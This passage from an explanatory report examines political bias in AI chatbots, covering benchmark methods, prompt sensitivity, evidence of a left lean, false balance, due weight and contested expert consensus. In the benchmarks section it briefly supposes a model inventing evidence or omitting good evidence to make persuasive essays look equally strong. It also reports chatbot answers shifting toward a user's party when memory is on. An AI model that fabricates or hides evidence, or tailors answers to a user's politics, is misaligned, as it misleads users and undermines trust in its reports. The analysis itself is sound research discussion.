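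The study has two limitations. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded word in the Thai prompts would have shifted every model's Thai answers together and looked like an effect of the language. The study also judged each model's neutral texts by comparing them with other texts from the same model. If all of a model's texts about immigration leaned left, including its arguments against immigration, the neutral ones could still fall exactly in the middle. The method is good at detecting inconsistency between languages, but it can miss a lean that a model has in all of them, which may be one reason the choice of model mattered so little.

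The systematic pattern accounted for only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences among the ten texts within each combination, which the researchers attribute mostly to prompt wording. Language accounted for about 7% of the total variation and the model for about 1%. Averages over many prompts can still be reliable, but a single screenshot of a biased answer is very weak evidence about a model.

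Researchers had already seen this problem with political quizzes. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in the instructions altered models' answers to the Political Compass Test, and that models answered differently when they could write freely instead of picking an option. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) then compared that test with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. The study put both sets of statements to 11 models in 30 different ways.

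The quiz and the survey mostly agreed on how they ranked the eleven models. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.71 for economic statements and 0.60 for cultural ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two rankings put about 8 pairs in opposite orders on economics and 11 on culture. The choice of statement could still matter a great deal. GPT-3.5 gave a right-wing answer on the quiz, agreeing that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and a left-wing answer on the survey, agreeing that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

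Changing the words that introduced a statement could move a model from left-wing to right-wing. An early version of Llama 2 scored as moderately left-wing when the researchers asked for its "opinion" and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". This was a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The results varied less for models that had been trained to follow instructions. All 11 models are now old, so the exact figures don't apply to current ones, but the study gives good reason to distrust any quiz result based on a single wording.

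Users' chat histories are another source of variation. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's preliminary results, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's party when its memory of earlier conversations was on. The shift was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but a benchmark that starts every conversation without that memory will not detect it.

### A left lean that recurs

The rankings conflict, but in many of the tests, default answers to questions about American politics tend to lean left. All six models in the Post's test gave more answers with only left-leaning arguments than with only right-leaning ones. The six included Grok and Arya, a model that the social network Gab markets as conservative. The lean was smaller in the critic's version of the test but didn't disappear. Without the fringe questions, and under a stricter scoring rule that counted any preference, 73% of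 GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's still leaned at least slightly left. Faulborn and colleagues found no clearly right-wing model, and they found that further training in following instructions moved models to the left. American readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study saw a similar slant in models' answers, and NewsBench's graders found it in three of four models.

These studies used different methods, including quizzes, free text, human readers and grader models, so an error in any one method is unlikely to explain the pattern. They aren't fully independent, though, because the Post reused Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions, and any slant in the wording would affect both. Grok is a partial exception to the pattern. NewsBench's graders found that its biased answers mostly leaned right, and Convovo's result supports this.

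The pattern doesn't clearly extend to other countries. In the Swedish study, the centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as good news, but the method makes that result likely for any model that writes neutral texts. A neutral text scores 0, a party that agrees with a proposal scores 1, and a party that completely agrees scores 2. A model that was always neutral would therefore appear closest to whichever party, left or right, had the mildest positions. Grok's departures are easier to interpret. It was much more favourable than the other models to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, and it leaned against a third legal gender while the others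 leaned in favour.

The evidence supports the claim that when people ask popular models about American politics in English, the answers favour the left more often than the right, by the standards of current American parties. It doesn't support any particular figure for the size of the lean. In one experiment, the share of GPT-5.5's answers that leaned left fell from 80% to 16%. The evidence also doesn't show that every left-leaning answer is a fault. The Post scores an answer the same way whether it omits a reasonable conservative argument or one that, as The Decoder points out, conflicts with the scientific consensus.

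## What a neutral model should say when the evidence favours one side

A model that always gives both parties' claims equal space will sometimes give a false claim as much space as a true one. Whether it should depends largely on the kind of question the user asked.

### Four kinds of political question

A factual question is settled when nearly all the specialists who have studied it give the same answer, and disputed when they disagree or the evidence is too thin to support an answer. A value question would stay open even if everyone agreed on the facts. A mixed question combines facts and values, often in a single word such as "fair".

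| Kind of question | Example from the left | Example from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity | Humans are not warming the climate |
| Disputed fact | Voter ID laws keep many minority voters from voting | Minimum wages destroy many jobs |
| Value | The state should never execute anyone | Some murderers deserve to die |
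| Mixed | The rich don't pay their fair share of tax | Immigrants are an unfair burden on taxpayers |

Both claims in the first row are false. The public can still disagree about a settled fact, because a fact is settled when the people who study the evidence agree on it.

A model can separate fact from value in a question such as whether immigrants place an unfair burden on taxpayers. How much tax immigrants pay and what public services they use are factual matters, though economists dispute some of the figures. How large a burden would be unfair is a question of value. The model can answer the factual part and set out the main positions on what would be unfair.

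### Truth-seeking against neutrality

The White House order requires models to be both truthful and ideologically neutral, which is difficult when one party disputes a settled fact. If a user asks whether humans are warming the climate, "yes" is accurate, but some Republicans will think the model has sided with the Democrats. Giving equal space to the theory that the warming is natural would treat the two sides alike but misinform the user.

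The order forbids developers to slant answers toward "ideological dogmas". If reporting a well-supported finding doesn't count as slanting, the conflict disappears. This is probably the best reading, but people would still disagree about which claims are findings and which are dogmas. Vought's memorandum notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but it gives no similar guidance for a chatbot that answers voters' questions. It does let agencies ask how a system prompt handles information that is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", which comes close to separating disputed facts from questions of value.

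Companies' own aims can conflict in the same way. In training, Anthropic has used a character trait in which Claude presents objective data but does not "challenge existing beliefs". If a user believes that nuclear power is deadlier than coal, Claude cannot present the data without challenging that belief.

Readers may also see a judgement about the evidence as partisan. A participant in Stray and colleagues' survey thought Claude seemed biased because it had called one view of birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". That phrase could be a fair assessment of a weak legal argument or a slanted description of a reasonable one, and the participant's reaction doesn't show which.

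According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), studies have found that models focused on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side. On a test of 100 settled questions where the evidence supports the left's answer to 60 and the right's answer to 40, a model that got everything right would appear to lean left. It would have to get at least 10 answers wrong to agree with each side equally often. If the test's designer chose 50 questions of each type instead, the accurate model would appear neutral.

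Accuracy about settled facts is unlikely to explain all of the left lean researchers have found in popular models. Stray and colleagues found a liberal lean in most models even on issues that depend on values.

### False balance and due weight

False balance means giving claims equal attention when the evidence for them is unequal. The best-known study of it, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 news articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. It uses "bias" to mean a departure from the scientific consensus, not a preference for a party.

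They classified 340 of the articles by how they covered the cause of the warming:

| Coverage | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the view that humans contribute | 20 | 6% |
| Both views, with emphasis on human causes | 120 | 35% |
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 179 | 53% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubts | 21 | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the second type matched the science best, so they weren't asking newspapers to leave sceptics out. They cite earlier research suggesting that journalists substitute balance for checking claims because they lack the time or expertise. A developer who trains a model to give both sides of everything could be making the same substitution.

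The study measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the blog Inkstain, objected that surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the consensus despite this coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff had named the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, among industry lobby groups, and in *Journalistic Balancing Act?* it accused them of making a case for censorship. That charge is hard to reconcile with their preference for articles that still reported the sceptics' view.

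Wikipedia's "due weight" rule requires editors to give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with the public. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, similarly requires "due impartiality", meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time.

For example, if 5% of specialists and 30% of the public reject a finding, a model writing a 200-word answer could divide the space in three ways:

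| Rule | Words for the finding | Words for the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to public opinion | 140 | 60 |
| In proportion to specialists' opinion | 190 | 10 |

Ten words are enough to say that a few specialists disagree, but not to explain why. A user who wanted their reasons could ask. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which sides to include by counting people rather than ideas. Under that rule, a position held by 30% of the public could qualify even if almost no specialist accepted it.

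Due weight can also be ambiguous. Vlahos and colleagues gave their grader models a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. It tells them not to exaggerate fringe views and not to state "seriously contested assertions" as facts. When politicians contest a claim that scientists don't, a grader could use either instruction to justify its verdict.

### When "settled" is a political judgement

Giving views due weight requires someone to decide what the experts agree on, and that person's politics can affect the decision. Boykoff and Boykoff's study is an example. They also classified 367 articles by how they covered what to do about global warming, and 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The researchers counted this as bias too, because they believed scientists had agreed that "immediate and mandatory actions are necessary".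 Part of their evidence for this was a United Nations treaty, which is an agreement between governments. Scientists can estimate how much a policy would reduce warming, but whether to make it mandatory also depends on how people weigh costs, benefits and their own freedom.

Four years later, Maxwell Boykoff objected to a moderator's having asked Republican presidential candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". He said this combined two questions, because scientists clearly agreed about the cause, but the seriousness of the threat was a judgement open to legitimate debate. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) pointed out that the 2004 paper had made the same mistake. If a developer had used that paper to write a grader's instructions, the grader would have penalised models for describing opponents of mandatory action fairly.

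Expert bodies have also presented doubtful judgements as expert knowledge. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Twenty-seven scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* in February 2020 condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. A year later Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made, then lifted the ban after three months as investigations continued. US intelligence agencies have since disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

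These cases support a strong argument against deferring to experts. If most specialists in a field share a political outlook, they may not notice the assumptions that come with it, and few colleagues will challenge them. Their agreement then looks like strong evidence even if it partly reflects their politics. A model that followed the consensus would repeat their mistake to every user who asked, including those who would otherwise have heard from a critic.

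Experts can be wrong together, but that doesn't make equal space a better rule. Equal space misrepresents the evidence on every settled question, including the many that experts have got right. The cases above also had warning signs. The claims about climate policy and homosexuality contained value judgements, and the *Lancet* letter appeared within two months of the first reports of the disease. A developer could reserve "settled" for claims that contain no value judgement, rest on several independent kinds of evidence, and are accepted by specialists with different politics. This would exclude some true claims, but the model could still call them probable.

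### What the benchmarks reward

Most neutrality benchmarks don't measure accuracy. None of OpenAI's five axes does, so a polite, even-toned answer with an invented statistic could get a perfect score. The axes do allow a model to disagree with a user about facts and to leave out views that aren't legitimate. OpenAI also excluded answers that use web search from the test, so the scores don't reflect which sources a model retrieves.

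Anthropic's aim, as quoted by Fortune (2025), is for Claude to treat competing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". This is compatible with accuracy, because a model can analyse two claims equally well and conclude that only one is true. Equal treatment is harder in persuasive essays. An honest model has much less evidence for an essay arguing that humans aren't warming the climate than for one arguing that they are. A model could make the two essays equally strong by inventing evidence for the weaker case or by leaving good evidence out of the stronger one. Anthropic's grader might detect the invented evidence, but the omission would be harder to detect.

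This concern applies to the 99% scores that Anthropic reported in October 2026. If the test still had 1,350 pairs, a 99% score means about 14 failed. Either very few pairs involved claims with unequal support, or the grader missed the difference, or the models wrote equally strong cases for unequal claims. Anthropic could find out by labelling each pair by how evenly the evidence supports its two sides and publishing a separate score for each group.

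Graders also differ on whether a model should reach a verdict. The grader instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) penalise "verdict avoidance", which means listing facts about both sides without assessing them. This is right when the question is about a settled fact. But a model that recommended abolishing the death penalty to avoid being penalised would violate OpenAI's rule against personal political opinions. Neither rule works for all four kinds of question.

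Forum AI's rules come closest to handling the difference between settled and disputed claims. Goldfarb and colleagues treat "false equivalence" between claims with strong and weak evidence as a failure of neutrality, and NewsBench scores factual accuracy separately. But Wilde and colleagues told their human raters to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Claims that are ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement count as true. A model could therefore state flatly that voter ID laws reduce minority turnout, or that they don't, and might pass either way. The score can miss this kind of overconfidence about disputed claims, although it detects errors about settled facts.

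People can disagree about even clear errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's grader had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the grader was right or had found a real problem, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

Studies of readers' judgements have a different gap, which is how to handle factual disputes. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes in its account of Hall's work on perceived slant that slant is harder to evaluate when people debate basic facts. Stray and colleagues left out purely factual disputes. They suspect that most of these are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them, which depends partly on people's values. That may be true of disputes over voter ID laws, but the death rates of nuclear power and coal are not a matter of opinion.

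### Options and the line between fact and value

Testers could score accuracy separately from neutrality, so that a buyer could see when a model does well on one and badly on the other. This assumes that testers can isolate factual claims and check them without taking a political position. They can usually do so for a death rate, but not for "the rich pay too little tax". They would still need the neutrality score, because an answer can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is true.

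Another option is to require neutrality only on value questions. A model could then answer factual questions as the evidence warrants, even if one party disliked the result. But whether the model should answer would depend on how the question is classified. It should give a verdict on "Is climate change a serious threat?" if that counts as a factual question, but not if it counts as a value question. Whoever classifies the questions could settle a political dispute by classifying it as factual, as Boykoff and Boykoff did with climate policy.

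Weighting views by evidence, as in due weight, doesn't require a sharp boundary, because support can vary from overwhelming to weak. But it assumes that people with different politics can agree on how strong the evidence is, and it gives no guidance on pure value questions. Even if most criminologists opposed the death penalty, their expertise in its effects wouldn't give their moral views extra weight.

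The options work better together. A model asked whether climate change is a serious threat could say plainly that humans are causing it, give a range for the expected damage, and explain that people disagree about how much to sacrifice now for future generations. Testers could check whether the first part is accurate, the second matches the research, and the third is even-handed. They would still need a rule for answers too short to contain all three parts.

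Several kinds of evidence would help developers choose between these options:

- Agreement on sorting. Specialists from both parties could independently sort several hundred questions into the four kinds. If they agreed on nearly all of them, limiting neutrality to value questions would be practical. If they disagreed mostly about mixed questions, testers could split those into parts and try again.
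- The record of expert consensus. Researchers could list claims that expert bodies called settled in 2000 and count how many later proved wrong. If 2 out of 100 did, deferring to experts would be fairly safe. If 15 did, and 12 of those errors had favoured the same party, models should express more doubt on similar questions.
- Effects on readers. An experiment could randomly give people equal-space, due-weight or one-sided answers about settled facts, then test what they believed and how much they trusted the model. Due weight would be hard to justify if it made one party's supporters stop listening without making anyone better informed.
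- Approval and accuracy. Stray and colleagues could test their prediction that seeking approval from both sides favours accuracy. They would need to repeat their survey on factual questions with known answers and check whether the answers that both sides liked best were also the most accurate.
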